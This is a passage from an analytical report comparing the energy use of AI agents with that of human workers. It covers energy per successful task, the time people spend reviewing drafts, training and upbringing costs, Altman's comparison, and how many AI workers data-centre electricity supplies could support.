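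*Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy used by a whole server while a single agent worked through 50 tasks, using a 27-billion-weight model. Each task took 2,989 kilojoules, or 0.83 kWh, five times what a brain uses in a full working day. The server drew 1.4 kilowatts on average, and the GPUs accounted for only 56% of that. When the agent ran tests or searched files, the GPUs were almost idle, but the rest of the server kept drawing power. With no other users sharing that power draw, each output token took 58 joules, 63 times as much as when the same server was busy with many chat requests.

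Cho and colleagues' agent used a model of the same size on the same benchmark but took only 57 kilojoules (16 watt-hours) per task, 1/52 as much as Luo and colleagues' agent. Cho and colleagues measured only the GPU and subtracted its idle power, whereas Luo and colleagues measured the whole server. Luo's agent also wrote more, about 51,000 tokens per task against 15,000. At the busy server's energy per token, those 51,000 tokens would have taken only 13 watt-hours. But the busy server was answering chat prompts, and an agent's longer context would raise that figure.

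Abkin, Flesher and colleagues (2026) come closest to normal working conditions in *Understanding the Energy Cost of Quantized Agents on Shared GPUs*. Their agents shared a GPU and worked on a mix of software repairs and data-analysis tasks. They counted only results that passed an independent check, but included the energy used by failed attempts. With up to 4 or 16 agents allowed to run at once, the GPU and the server's main processors used 89 to 133 kilojoules (25 to 37 watt-hours) per correct result.

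These studies did not time people on the same tasks. If an average task stands for half an hour of skilled work, a workday contains 16 of them:

| Agent | What the energy covers | Wh per task | kWh per workday-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, one agent on its own server | whole server | 830 per attempt | 13 |
| Cho and colleagues, 27 billion weights | GPU above idle | 16 per attempt | 0.26 |
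| Cho and colleagues, 3 billion weights active | GPU above idle | 2.9 per attempt | 0.05 |
| Abkin and colleagues, agents sharing a GPU | GPU and processors | 25–37 per correct result | 0.4–0.6 |

Abkin and colleagues' agents therefore used about 2.5 to 4 times the brain's energy, not counting cooling or the rest of the server. The half-hour is a guess, and if the tasks take people an hour, all the figures in the last column halve. Leading commercial models use more energy per token than these small ones, but they finish work that the small ones can't.

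### Failed attempts

A failed attempt uses electricity and produces nothing, so the energy for a useful result depends on how often the agent succeeds:

**Energy per accepted result = energy per attempt ÷ success rate**

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) applies the same idea to money, and includes a human expert among the options so that the cost is finite even when every model fails. Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Energy per Successful Goal*, tested it with energy on 11,621 small tasks. In one example, an agent used 160 and 167 joules on two failed tries, then 159 joules on a third that succeeded. Counting only the successful try would miss two thirds of the energy. In their retry experiments on reasoning tasks, each failure added about as much energy as a complete attempt. Ranking models by energy per success instead of energy per task changed the top-ranked model in 6 of 14 comparisons.

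An agent can finish a task and still get it wrong. On one benchmark of tool use, the model Granite 8B completed all 30 tasks but passed none of the checks. Counting completed tasks would have given a plausible figure for energy per task, even though none of the results were correct.

Harder work raises the energy mainly through the success rate. Cho and colleagues ran a team of agents called BOAD on SWE-bench Verified and on a newer set of faults, SWE-Bench-Live:

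| BOAD with the 27-billion-weight model | Wh per attempt | Success rate | Wh per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 71.8% | 34 |
| SWE-Bench-Live | 32 | 23.0% | 141 |

Each attempt took 31% more energy on the newer tasks, but each success took four times as much. Failed attempts also raise the energy per success for weak models on small machines. The coding agent in *AgentStop* (2026) solved 18.8% of SWE-bench Verified and used about 3 watt-hours on each failure. It failed more than four times for every success, wasting about 13 watt-hours.

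Methods that save energy on each token can therefore use more energy per task. Abkin and colleagues compared two compressed versions of the same model, with weights stored at 4 bits and 8 bits. Given the same requests, the 4-bit version used 23 to 25% less energy. When four agents worked freely, the 4-bit version used 49% more energy per correct result, because it wrote about twice as much and succeeded less often. In one case both versions sent a malformed command to a statistics tool. The 8-bit version corrected it and finished in four steps, while the 4-bit version repeated the mistake until it reached the 250-step limit. An earlier study, *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026), found a similar reversal on a database query.

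Dividing by the success rate assumes that someone notices each failure and that the next attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. The energy used depends on how soon people catch mistakes. Suppose a day's work has eight steps that each succeed 80% of the time. If someone checks every step and repeats the failures, the work takes 1.25 times the energy of a perfect run. If nobody checks until the end of the day, only 17% of runs have no mistakes, and getting one takes about six times the energy of a perfect run.

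### The time people spend checking

Checking the AI's output takes human labour, which offsets some of the labour the AI saves. According to *Counting the Bandages*, an expert takes 109 minutes to review one AI draft of a GDPval task, or 27% of the 404 minutes needed to do the task from scratch. Even if the AI produced a perfect draft instantly, the expert could work at most 3.7 times as fast.

*GDPval* calculates that experts who keep requesting new drafts from GPT-5 until they accept one work only 1.39 times as fast as they would alone, which implies that they accept about 39% of drafts. An accepted result then takes, on average, 2.6 drafts and 280 minutes of reviewing. The reviewer's brain uses 93 watt-hours in that time, compared with 135 watt-hours for doing the task without AI.

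The brain energy is small beside the AI's, but the lost time makes a big difference to the power ratio. If the aim is to free up human labour, the AI's energy should be divided by the hours it actually saves. The next table does this for the office-task estimate of 50 to 500 watt-hours per draft:

| Drafts accepted | AI energy per accepted task | Human time saved | Power ratio, whole task | Power ratio, time saved |
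|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50–500 Wh | 295 minutes | 0.4–3.7 | 0.5–5 |
| 80% | 63–625 Wh | 268 minutes | 0.5–4.6 | 0.7–7 |
| 39% | 130–1,280 Wh | 125 minutes | 1–9.5 | 3–31 |

At GPT-5's acceptance rate, the ratio is more than eight times the simple estimate. If experts accepted fewer than 27% of drafts, reviewing would take longer than doing the work, so the AI would save no labour, however little electricity it used.

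The bottom row is a pessimistic estimate. The 39% counts only drafts that beat the expert's own work, but an employer would also accept many that were just as good. An expert can often fix a flawed draft faster than review a new one, and models stronger than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, should get more drafts accepted. But people still do much of the work of guiding models through long tasks. OpenAI found that between January and July 2026, its researchers had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

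## What changes when bodies, upbringing and model training are counted?

Counting the body that keeps a brain alive, and the chips and months of training a model needs before it can do any work, changes the comparison more than better measurements could. The human power figure can rise from 20 watts to about 10,000. Training can account for nearly all of the AI's energy use or almost none, depending on how much work the trained model does.

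### From one brain to a rich country's energy use

A body at rest uses about 100 watts, including the brain's 20. A common rule of thumb for the United States is that farming, processing, transport and cooking use about ten units of fuel for each unit of food energy people eat, so supplying the body's 100 watts takes about 1,000 watts of fuel.

Office workers also use energy in their buildings. *MADP* (2026), which describes an AI system for processing documents, assumes 10 square metres of office per worker and 160 kWh per square metre a year, or 7.3 kWh a day over 220 working days. Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*, instead count home electricity, which averages 4,437 kWh a year per person in the US, or about 500 watts of continuous use. They put all US energy use, including transport and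 industry, at 88,200 kWh a year per person, or about 10,000 watts.

The last column compares each figure with the 0.5 to 5 kWh that AI probably uses for a day of human work:

| What counts as the person's energy | Watts | kWh in eight hours | AI energy ÷ human energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 | 0.16 | 3–31 |
| Whole body | 100 | 0.8 | 0.6–6 |
| Home electricity, US average | 500 | 4.1 | 0.1–1.2 |
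| Office space | 910 | 7.3 | 0.07–0.7 |
| Food production, rule of thumb | 1,000 | 8 | 0.06–0.6 |
| All energy use, US average | 10,000 | 81 | 0.006–0.06 |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some energy twice. The food and national figures are mostly fuel, while AI's energy is counted as electricity. A power station that burns fuel uses two to three units of fuel energy to produce one unit of electricity, so AI's ratios in those rows should be up to three times as high. Even with that correction, AI uses less than a fifth of the energy an average American uses in eight hours.

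*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) measured a case between the first two rows. The open model GLM 5.2 used 0.12 kWh per professional task and saved an expert 1.64 hours on average, or 73 watt-hours per hour saved. That is 3.6 times what a brain uses in an hour, but less than what a body uses. Compared with experts who already used AI, the model saved 65% less time per joule, which raised the energy per hour saved to about 210 watt-hours, twice what a body uses.

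### Twenty years of growing up

In an article on brains and AI training, Foxxe Labs calculates that a 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) in its first twenty years and a 100-watt body 17.5 MWh. If the person then works 1,800 hours a year for 40 years, that energy adds 49 watt-hours to each hour of work if only the brain is counted, or 243 if the whole body is.

For the AI system that uses 100 watt-hours to do an hour of an analyst's work, the power ratio was 5. Adding upbringing to the brain's 20 watt-hours lowers the ratio to about 1.4. Counting the rest of the body as well lowers it to 0.3.

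At the US average for all energy use, one person accounts for about 1,760 MWh over twenty years. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, took 1,287 MWh of electricity, according to a 2021 study led by David Patterson that Foxxe Labs cites. An American childhood therefore uses about as much energy as training GPT-3 did, though most of the childhood energy comes from fuel rather than electricity.

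### Spreading a training run over many workers

Newer models take much more energy to train. Foxxe Labs gives about 21,600 MWh for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, citing Meta's documentation, and very roughly 40,000 MWh for a model of GPT-5's class. The second figure is an outside estimate and very uncertain, but a simple calculation gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-5 took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would use about 48,000 MWh on H100s running at 40% of their rated speed and drawing 1,380 watts each, including overhead.

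Training a model uses energy once, and all copies of the model share that total. The table spreads 40,000 MWh of training energy over different amounts of work and adds each share to Epoch AI's central estimate of 2.1 kWh of inference per workday. A worker-year here is 1,800 hours, or 225 eight-hour days.

| Work the model does in its lifetime | Training energy per workday | Training's share of the total | Power ratio with training |
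|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 worker-years | 178 kWh | 99% | 1,120 |
| 1 million worker-years | 0.18 kWh | 8% | 14 |
| 100 million worker-years | 0.002 kWh | 0.1% | 13 |

Inference has used as much energy as training once a model has done about 85,000 worker-years of work. OpenAI's 2025 chips, doing the work of 7 million people a day, would do that much in less than three days and reach a million worker-years in about a month. A human education can't be spread across many workers in this way, because each new worker has to grow up and learn separately.

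The 40,000 MWh covers only the run that produced the finished model. Foxxe Labs points out that headline figures leave out failed attempts, earlier versions and dead ends. AI companies don't publish the total, but inference's share of OpenAI's chips, about 44% in 2025, allows a rough estimate. If electricity divides the same way, each kilowatt-hour of inference came with about 1.3 kilowatt-hours of research and training. Including that raises the 2.1 kWh per workday to 4.8 kWh, or 30 times the brain's energy. *Evaluating the Environmental Impact of using SLMs and Prompt Engineering* (2026) cites earlier work that puts inference at about 60% of AI's lifetime emissions, which would imply 3.5 kWh.

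The energy of a single training run is almost negligible per copy when many copies share it, but the industry's total energy use for development stays large because companies keep training new models. Counting all of that energy against today's work probably overstates what the work requires, since much of it goes into models that will be used later.

Making the chips adds less. Ren and colleagues cite estimates that manufacturing accounts for roughly 10 to 30% of a server's carbon footprint, depending on how long the server lasts. If manufacturing's share of energy is the same, including it raises the 2.1 kWh to 2.3 to 3 kWh. To be cautious, Ren and colleagues double the AI's operating emissions, and the same allowance for energy would give 4.2 kWh.

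### Altman's comparison

OpenAI's Sam Altman argued for counting upbringing at an event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). He mentioned twenty years of life and all the food eaten in that time, then the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived.

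MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) describes criticism from industry leaders and sustainability advocates. Futurism called the comments "tone-deaf" and wrote that AI leaders often sound contemptuous of the human race. The American Bazaar reported that people online called the comparison "dystopian". These critics mostly objected to treating a person's life as a production cost, an objection that energy figures can't settle.

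Altman's comparison favours AI only if people use the model a great deal. A 40,000 MWh training run takes as much energy as about 2,300 human bodies use in their first twenty years. Over 40-year careers, those people would do about 91,000 worker-years of work. A model has to do more work than that before its training takes less energy per worker-year than a person's upbringing. A model used at the scale of OpenAI's services would easily do so.

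His point about evolution is weaker, because language models learn from text written by people and so depend on the same evolution and civilisation. Counting that history adds it to both sides of the comparison. The same objection applies to Foxxe Labs' similar argument that a newborn's brain comes with hundreds of millions of years of evolution built in, and that a training run is tiny by comparison.

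Altman also said that the fair comparison is the energy needed to answer a question once the model is trained, and that AI has "probably" caught up on this measure. That seems right for short answers. He put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which a brain uses in about a minute and a whole body in about 12 seconds. Over a full day of work, though, AI probably uses at least three times a brain's energy and may use more than a whole body's.

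### Emissions from writing and drawing

*The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known whole-life comparison. Bill Tomlinson, an informatics professor, told UC Irvine (2023) that he had been fairly sure AI was "an environmental blight". He still thought it looked terrible compared with a word processor, but argued that the right comparison was with a human collaborator, because AI was doing that job.

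The human estimate is based on everything a person emits in a year, about 15 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent for a US resident, or 1.7 kg an hour. At an assumed writing speed of 300 words an hour, a rate attributed to Mark Twain, a 250-word page takes about 50 minutes. An illustration takes 3.2 hours, calculated by dividing a typical project price of $200 by an hourly rate of $62.50.

The estimate for ChatGPT adds a share of the training emissions to an informal figure of 0.38 grams per query. It assumes that OpenAI retrained the model every month, emitting 552 tonnes each time, and that the model answered 10 million queries a day. On those assumptions, training adds 1.84 grams per query, more than four fifths of the total.

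| Task | US resident | Resident of India | AI | Published ratio, human to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page of text | 1,400 g | 180 g | 1.6 g (BLOOM), 2.2 g (ChatGPT) | 130–1,500 |
| One illustration | 5,500 g | 690 g | 1.9 g (Midjourney), 2.2 g (DALL-E 2) | 310–2,900 |

The ratios for illustrations follow from the other columns, but those for text look too high. If one query produces one page, the ratio is about 80 to 900, which is still a large advantage for the AI. By the same study's figures, the laptop a person uses to write the page emits 27 grams in that time, 12 times as much as ChatGPT.

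Stefan Pauliuk criticised the method in *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression*, a blog post for the industrial ecology society IS4IE. A person's annual footprint includes holidays, home heating and public services, which have nothing to do with writing a page. He would count food and the writer's office space. He also noted that people often generate several AI drafts to get a usable one, and that the study left out infrastructure such as network switches and data centre buildings. He still expected AI to emit much less per page than a person, but objected to the quality of the analysis.

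A narrower count of the human carbon footprint supports him on both points. *MADP* includes only commuting, office heating and cooling, and equipment, and gets 3.5 kg per worker per day. That is about 365 grams for a page that takes 50 minutes to write, which is a quarter of the US figure but still 170 times ChatGPT's 2.2 grams. Even if ChatGPT needed ten drafts for each usable page, the human figure would be 17 times higher.

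Sasha Luccioni led the research on BLOOM's emissions that Tomlinson and colleagues used, but she rejected their comparison of people with AI. "You can’t compare the carbon emissions of people and objects," she said in a comment quoted by Techopedia, adding that people are more than their work.

### Later studies and harder tasks

Tomlinson and two of his co-authors returned to the question with Shaolei Ren. They counted only home electricity on the human side and left out training for both people and AI. A person takes 1.67 hours to write a 500-word page, which comes to 0.85 kWh of home electricity in the US. The model Llama-3-70B used about 0.02 kWh, 44 times less. The ratio falls to 3.4 with Indian home electricity and rises to about 860 with all US energy use. The brain alone uses 0.033 kWh in 1.67 hours, 1.7 times as much as the model.

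They warned that larger models could use more energy than human labour, especially in India. Neither study checked whether the AI's page was as good as the person's. A page of text is also an easy case, because a model can write it in a single pass.

Programming agents make dozens of passes and can use more energy than a human programmer. Luo and colleagues ran an agent alone on a server, and it used 830 watt-hours per bug fix. If a fix takes a programmer half an hour, the programmer's share of US home electricity in that time is about 250 watt-hours, so the agent used more than three times as much. Abkin and colleagues measured 25 to 37 watt-hours per correct result, which is far below the American figure but above the 20 watt-hours of home electricity that an Indian programmer would use in half an hour.

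Emissions from programming also depend on location. *Evaluating the Environmental Impact of using SLMs and Prompt Engineering* found that once a code-writing model was in use, the carbon intensity of the local grid affected emissions more than anything else. A task that uses the same amount of energy can therefore emit very different amounts of carbon on different grids.

The programmer's computer often stays on too. *Agentic AI Sustainability Assessment for Supply Chain Document Insights* (2025) includes the operator's workstation even when an AI agent does most of the work, because someone still has to fetch files, start the agent and check its output.

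### Choosing the boundary

An estimate of how many AI workers a grid can run should count only the electricity those workers add to the grid's load. The energy used to feed and raise people doesn't come from a data centre's power connection, and the electricity that trained the current model has already been used. Training the next model, however, draws on the same supply, so planners still have to set some power aside for it.

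AI's net environmental impact depends on what would have happened without it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that studies of AI's footprint rarely consider this, even though the work it replaces also uses energy. The main objection to whole-life comparisons is that most of a worker's emissions continue when AI does the work. A writer who loses an hour's work to ChatGPT still eats, heats a home and perhaps takes a holiday, so most of the 1.7 kg of emissions that Tomlinson and colleagues assign to that hour still occurs.

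The difference is large enough to change the sign of the result. At the US grid average of 0.39 kg of CO₂ per kWh, AI's 0.5 to 5 kWh per workday emits 0.2 to 2 kg:

| What stops when AI does a day of someone's work | Emissions avoided | Net change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 kg | up 0.2–2 kg |
| Commuting and office use | 3.5 kg | down 1.5–3.3 kg |
| Everything the person emits in eight hours (US) | 13.7 kg | down 11.7–13.5 kg |

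The middle row applies only if the employer gives up the office space and the worker doesn't start commuting somewhere else. Doubling the AI's emissions to account for chip manufacture, as Ren and colleagues do, would leave a small increase at the top of the range.

Ren and colleagues defend the whole-life method by arguing that an employer is "renting a portion of that person’s life" and should be held responsible for the emissions that come with it. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility for emissions that already happen, but it can't show how much they would fall if the employer switched to AI. The argument also seems inconsistent with their calculation, which attributes to the employer only the emissions from hours worked. If wages support a whole life, evenings and weekends should count too, and the human figure would be almost five times as high.

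Whole-life figures fit some decisions, such as whether a country should support a larger population or build more data centres to get the same extra work done. Choosing data centres would avoid the energy needed to feed, house and raise the additional people.

When work becomes cheaper, more of it also tends to get done. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) warns that using fewer resources per task does not guarantee lower total use. Tomlinson and colleagues make the same point, using the example of books, films and school worksheets tailored to every individual. At 2.2 grams each, about 640 AI-written pages emit as much as their method assigns to one page by an American writer, and the writer's own emissions continue.

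## How many AI workers can a given electricity supply run?

One gigawatt can run about 4 million AI workers if each draws 250 watts. It could run 50 million if each drew 20 watts, as a brain does, but only 400,000 if each drew 2.5 kilowatts. The world's data centres drew about 55 gigawatts on average in 2025, but only about a tenth of that went to AI inference. The rest went to ordinary computing and to training and testing AI models.

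### From gigawatts to workers

These three power levels correspond to different estimates of the energy AI needs to do a day of human work. At 20 watts, AI would be as efficient as a brain. At 250 watts, an AI worker uses 2 kWh in eight hours, close to the 2.1 kWh estimated from OpenAI's chips. At 2.5 kilowatts, it uses 20 kWh, the estimate based on token prices, which is probably several times too high.

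The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kWh, in 2025. Over the year's 8,760 hours, that is an average of 55 gigawatts. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects about 1,000 TWh by 2030, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. That is an average of 114 gigawatts. According to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), the projection comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which follows governments' adopted and announced policies.

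| Electricity supply | Workers at 20 W | Workers at 250 W | Workers at 2.5 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 50 million | 4 million | 400,000 |
| All data centres in 2025 (55 GW) | 2.8 billion | 220 million | 22 million |
| All data centres in 2030 (114 GW) | 5.7 billion | 460 million | 46 million |

In most of the evidence on finished work, an AI worker uses 0.5 to 5 kWh a day, or 63 to 625 watts. At that rate, one gigawatt could run 1.6 to 16 million workers.

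The data-centre figures are yearly averages, and a site's capacity (the most power it can draw) is usually much higher than its average draw. The research firm Gartner put data centres' peak demand at 104 gigawatts in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, nearly twice the IEA's average. The IEA says operators fill their buildings with servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. A newly opened one-gigawatt data centre may therefore run far fewer than 4 million workers for a while, even if it only runs inference.

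### How much of the electricity runs AI

Gartner estimates that servers built for AI used 95 TWh in 2025, an average of 11 gigawatts. It expects 175 TWh in 2026 and 258 TWh in 2027.

Epoch AI estimated that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. This is much more than Gartner's estimate of about 11 gigawatts, but different assumptions could explain the gap. Epoch AI multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling, whereas the figures for individual systems suggest a factor of a little under two. A factor of 1.9 would lower the total to 23 gigawatts. Epoch AI also assumed that all the chips run at full power, and it counted the stock at the end of the year. If the stock doubled during 2025 and the chips drew two thirds of their rated power, the 23 gigawatts would fall to an average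 of about 11 for the year, matching Gartner's estimate.

The next step is to subtract the computing capacity used for research and training, which the table assumes is half of every company's total. OpenAI's capacity in 2025 was split about evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Other companies may divide theirs differently, and a cloud provider that mostly hosts finished models would use a larger share for inference.

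| AI electricity | Half of it, for inference | Workers at 20 W | Workers at 250 W | Workers at 2.5 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 average (95 TWh) | 5.4 GW | 270 million | 22 million | 2.2 million |
| 2026 average (175 TWh) | 10 GW | 500 million | 40 million | 4 million |
| All AI chips sold by end of 2025, at full power (30 GW) | 15 GW | 750 million | 60 million | 6 million |
| 2030, at three times the 2025 level (285 TWh) | 16 GW | 810 million | 65 million | 6.5 million |
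| 2030, US only, if the recent trend continues (100 GW) | 50 GW | 2.5 billion | 200 million | 20 million |

The two rows for 2030 show how little forecasters agree. The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, and the table applies that growth to Gartner's 95 TWh. Gartner expects use to come close to that level in 2027. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gets 100 gigawatts by extending the recent trend, in which the power needs of data centres have roughly doubled every year. That is capacity, so the average draw would be lower, but it is still close to what the IEA projects for all the world's data centres together. Unlike a simple trend, the IEA's projection allows for construction delays.

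OpenAI reported an electricity supply of about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Half of 1.9 gigawatts would run 3.8 million workers at 250 watts each. This is consistent with Epoch AI's earlier median estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI. Epoch AI counted eight-hour workdays, so its estimate is equivalent to 2.3 million workers running around the clock, and OpenAI had fewer chips then.

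Epoch AI also estimated the capacity of five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) in December 2025. Together they had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. If the other four need as much power per unit of computing as OpenAI does, the five used about 6.7 gigawatts. With half of that going to inference, they could run 13 million workers at 250 watts each. The individual estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's 90% interval runs from 1 million to 2.5 million H100s.

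### Four jobs for each AI worker

The tables count workers at a given moment. An AI worker that runs all 168 hours of the week fills 4.2 full-time jobs of 40 hours each, so the 40 million workers in the 2026 row could fill about 170 million jobs. That is roughly the number of people who work in the United States, and a little under 5% of the world's 3.6 billion or so workers. With the same electricity supply, AI workers could fill 17 million jobs (0.5% of the world total) if they used 2.5 kilowatts each, or 2.1 billion (well over half) if they used 20 watts.

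The factor of 4.2 assumes that AI workers have useful work to do at all hours. Some work can wait for the night, such as a long programming task that someone sets up before going home, but customers want their questions answered promptly. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has cut users' quotas at busy times and encouraged them to use its models at quieter ones, which suggests that demand exceeds its chips' capacity at some hours and falls below it at others. If AI workers were busy for only half the week, each would replace 2.1 people.

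AI is not doing 170 million jobs. A large part of today's inference goes to chat and search. Epoch AI thinks Google is probably the largest producer of tokens, mainly because its search engine writes a summary above many results. The watts-per-worker figure is also based on programming and office tasks that models can already complete, while most of the world's 3.6 billion workers do something else, often with their hands.

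### AI workers compared with AI researchers

Matching the research staff of a leading AI company, which is a few thousand people at most, would take far less electricity than matching the world's workforce. About 1,200 AI workers running nonstop would match 5,000 full-time researchers. They would need 0.3 megawatts at 250 watts each, or 3 megawatts at 2.5 kilowatts each. Even the larger figure is less than the power reserved in Supermicro's plan for 1,152 Rubin chips.

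The introduction to Shulman's 80,000 Hours interview describes the supply of outstanding AI researchers growing from 10,000 to 10 million or more. Ten million full-time researchers would need 0.6 gigawatts at 250 watts and 6 gigawatts at 2.5 kilowatts. The lower figure is about a third of the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Electricity would therefore not prevent this growth, provided that AI can do the work.

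Computing power for experiments is a more serious obstacle. AI research consists largely of training and testing models, and Ostrovsky reports that companies use many times as much computing on experiments and discarded models as on the final training run. OpenAI had about 0.95 gigawatts for research at the end of 2025. That is 190 kilowatts each for 5,000 people, enough to run almost 140 H100s, but only 95 watts each for 10 million AI researchers, or about 7% of what one H100 needs. How much faster research would go depends on how far better ideas can make up for fewer tests per researcher.

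### The electricity needed for a billion AI workers

The calculation also works in reverse, from a number of workers to the electricity they need. The price-based model that puts a workday at 20 kWh gives a central estimate of about 5,000 TWh a year for one billion AI workers. This is 16% of the model's figure for world electricity, about 32,000 TWh. That figure is based on generation data, and power stations and grids use or lose some of the electricity before it reaches customers. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, which raises the share to 17%.

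A billion workers at 20 kWh a day use 5,000 TWh in 250 days, so the model counts ordinary full-time jobs rather than machines that run all week. It holds the efficiency of chips and AI models constant and leaves out training. The next table compares the model's totals with those for the same workforces at lower daily energy use.

| Jobs done by AI | Price-based model (20 kWh a day) | At 2 kWh a day | At the brain's 0.16 kWh a day |
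|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the human workforce | 2,000 TWh | 200 TWh | 16 TWh |
| 1 billion | 5,000 TWh | 500 TWh | 40 TWh |
| The whole human workforce | 20,000 TWh | 2,000 TWh | 160 TWh |
| Five times the human workforce | 100,000 TWh | 10,000 TWh | 800 TWh |

By the model's figures, even a tenth of the workforce would need four times the electricity that all data centres used in 2025. At 2 kWh a day each, a billion AI workers would use about as much as those data centres did. If AI workers were as efficient as the brain, the electricity the IEA projects for 2030 could run more than five times as many of them as there are human workers.

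The model also includes a scenario in which AI does half of all human work by 2030. It assumes that the world adds 1,000 TWh of generation a year for four years, or 4,000 TWh in all. The largest past annual increase was about 1,500 TWh. At 15 million tokens per workday, half of all work would need about 11,000 TWh, so the stated conclusion is that AI would have to average about 10 million tokens or fewer per workday. That seems to be a mistake, because 10 million tokens would still need about 7,300 TWh. By the model's arithmetic, fitting within 4,000 TWh requires an average of about 5.5 million.

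An extra 1,000 TWh a year is realistic for the whole world. The IEA expects electricity consumption to reach 30,700 TWh in 2027, an increase of about 1,050 TWh a year. But it attributes that growth to industry, household appliances, electric vehicles, air conditioning and heat pumps as well as data centres, so AI could have all of it only if other electricity use stopped growing.

### Shulman's upper case

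Shulman's estimate in the same 80,000 Hours interview starts from sunlight instead of power stations. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. People currently use energy at a rate of around 10¹³ watts. Capturing 5 to 10% of the sunlight would give at least 10¹⁶ watts, about a thousand times present use and enough for a million watts per person. If computers matched the efficiency of the brain:

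**1,000,000 W per person ÷ 20 W ≈ 50,000 brain equivalents per person**

The same million watts could instead run 10,000 robots that each use as much power as a human body.

Shulman then estimates the value of the work. A machine that works all 8,760 hours of the year at $100 an hour earns close to $1 million, so 50,000 of them would do about $50 billion worth of skilled work a year for each person alive. He used today's wages to show the scale, but wages would be unlikely to stay that high if skilled labour became so plentiful.

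The estimate makes three large assumptions: computers as efficient as brains, software as good as the most skilled people, and an energy system a thousand times larger than today's. Even if computers were less efficient than brains, a million watts per person would still support 4,000 AI workers at 250 watts each, or 400 at 2.5 kilowatts each. Building the energy system is the hard part, because solar panels or other generators would have to capture a large fraction of the planet's sunlight, and all the energy they supplied would end up as heat. The interview's introduction describes the Earth's ability to get rid of waste heat as the physical limit that is hardest to engineer around. Shulman's estimate is therefore best read as one of what physics allows on Earth, not of when it might happen.

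### Does power or chips run out first?

The price of electricity is unlikely to limit the number of AI workers. At 6 cents per kWh, electricity makes up about 6% of the yearly cost of building and powering a data centre, so doubling its price would add little to the total.

Ostrovsky argues that supply will probably follow demand because energy is a small share of total costs, so a company that can pay for the chips can usually pay for the power. For example, Elon Musk's company xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days, which is enough power for 560,000 workers at 250 watts each. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

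Getting enough power quickly is harder than paying for it. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds that grid constraints in the US and Europe are delaying new connections and projects, so developers are planning their own gas plants. A Gartner analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware said that power availability now constrains AI capacity. Morales's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026), a report on the IEA's November outlook, identifies the grid rather than chips as the bottleneck.

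On-site gas plants avoid the wait for a grid connection, but they face delays too. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, and the IEA describes a supply crunch. It calculates that a data centre relying on its own gas needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, because the load swings sharply and must be met even when a turbine fails or needs repair. Satellite images of such projects in the US show that about a fifth have begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, but doubts that building it will always be faster than waiting for the grid.

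The grid may have more spare capacity than the connection queues suggest. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting for connections worldwide. This total includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as large users such as data centres, so it is a poor measure of how much power AI is waiting for. The IEA finds that better grid technology and more flexible rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term.

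Flexible rules would let a data centre connect sooner if it agreed to use less power when the grid is under strain. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could free 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% at peak times, equivalent to a complete shutdown of about 22 hours a year. The 76 gigawatts is more than the world's data centres used on average in 2025. Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

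Chips are also in short supply. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that holds a model's weights and caches. The IEA reports that a shortage of this memory developed over about six months and expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one component, among the bottlenecks for new data centres, alongside gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines. Because of these bottlenecks, the IEA has kept its central projection for 2030 close to its 2025 projection, even though five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production.

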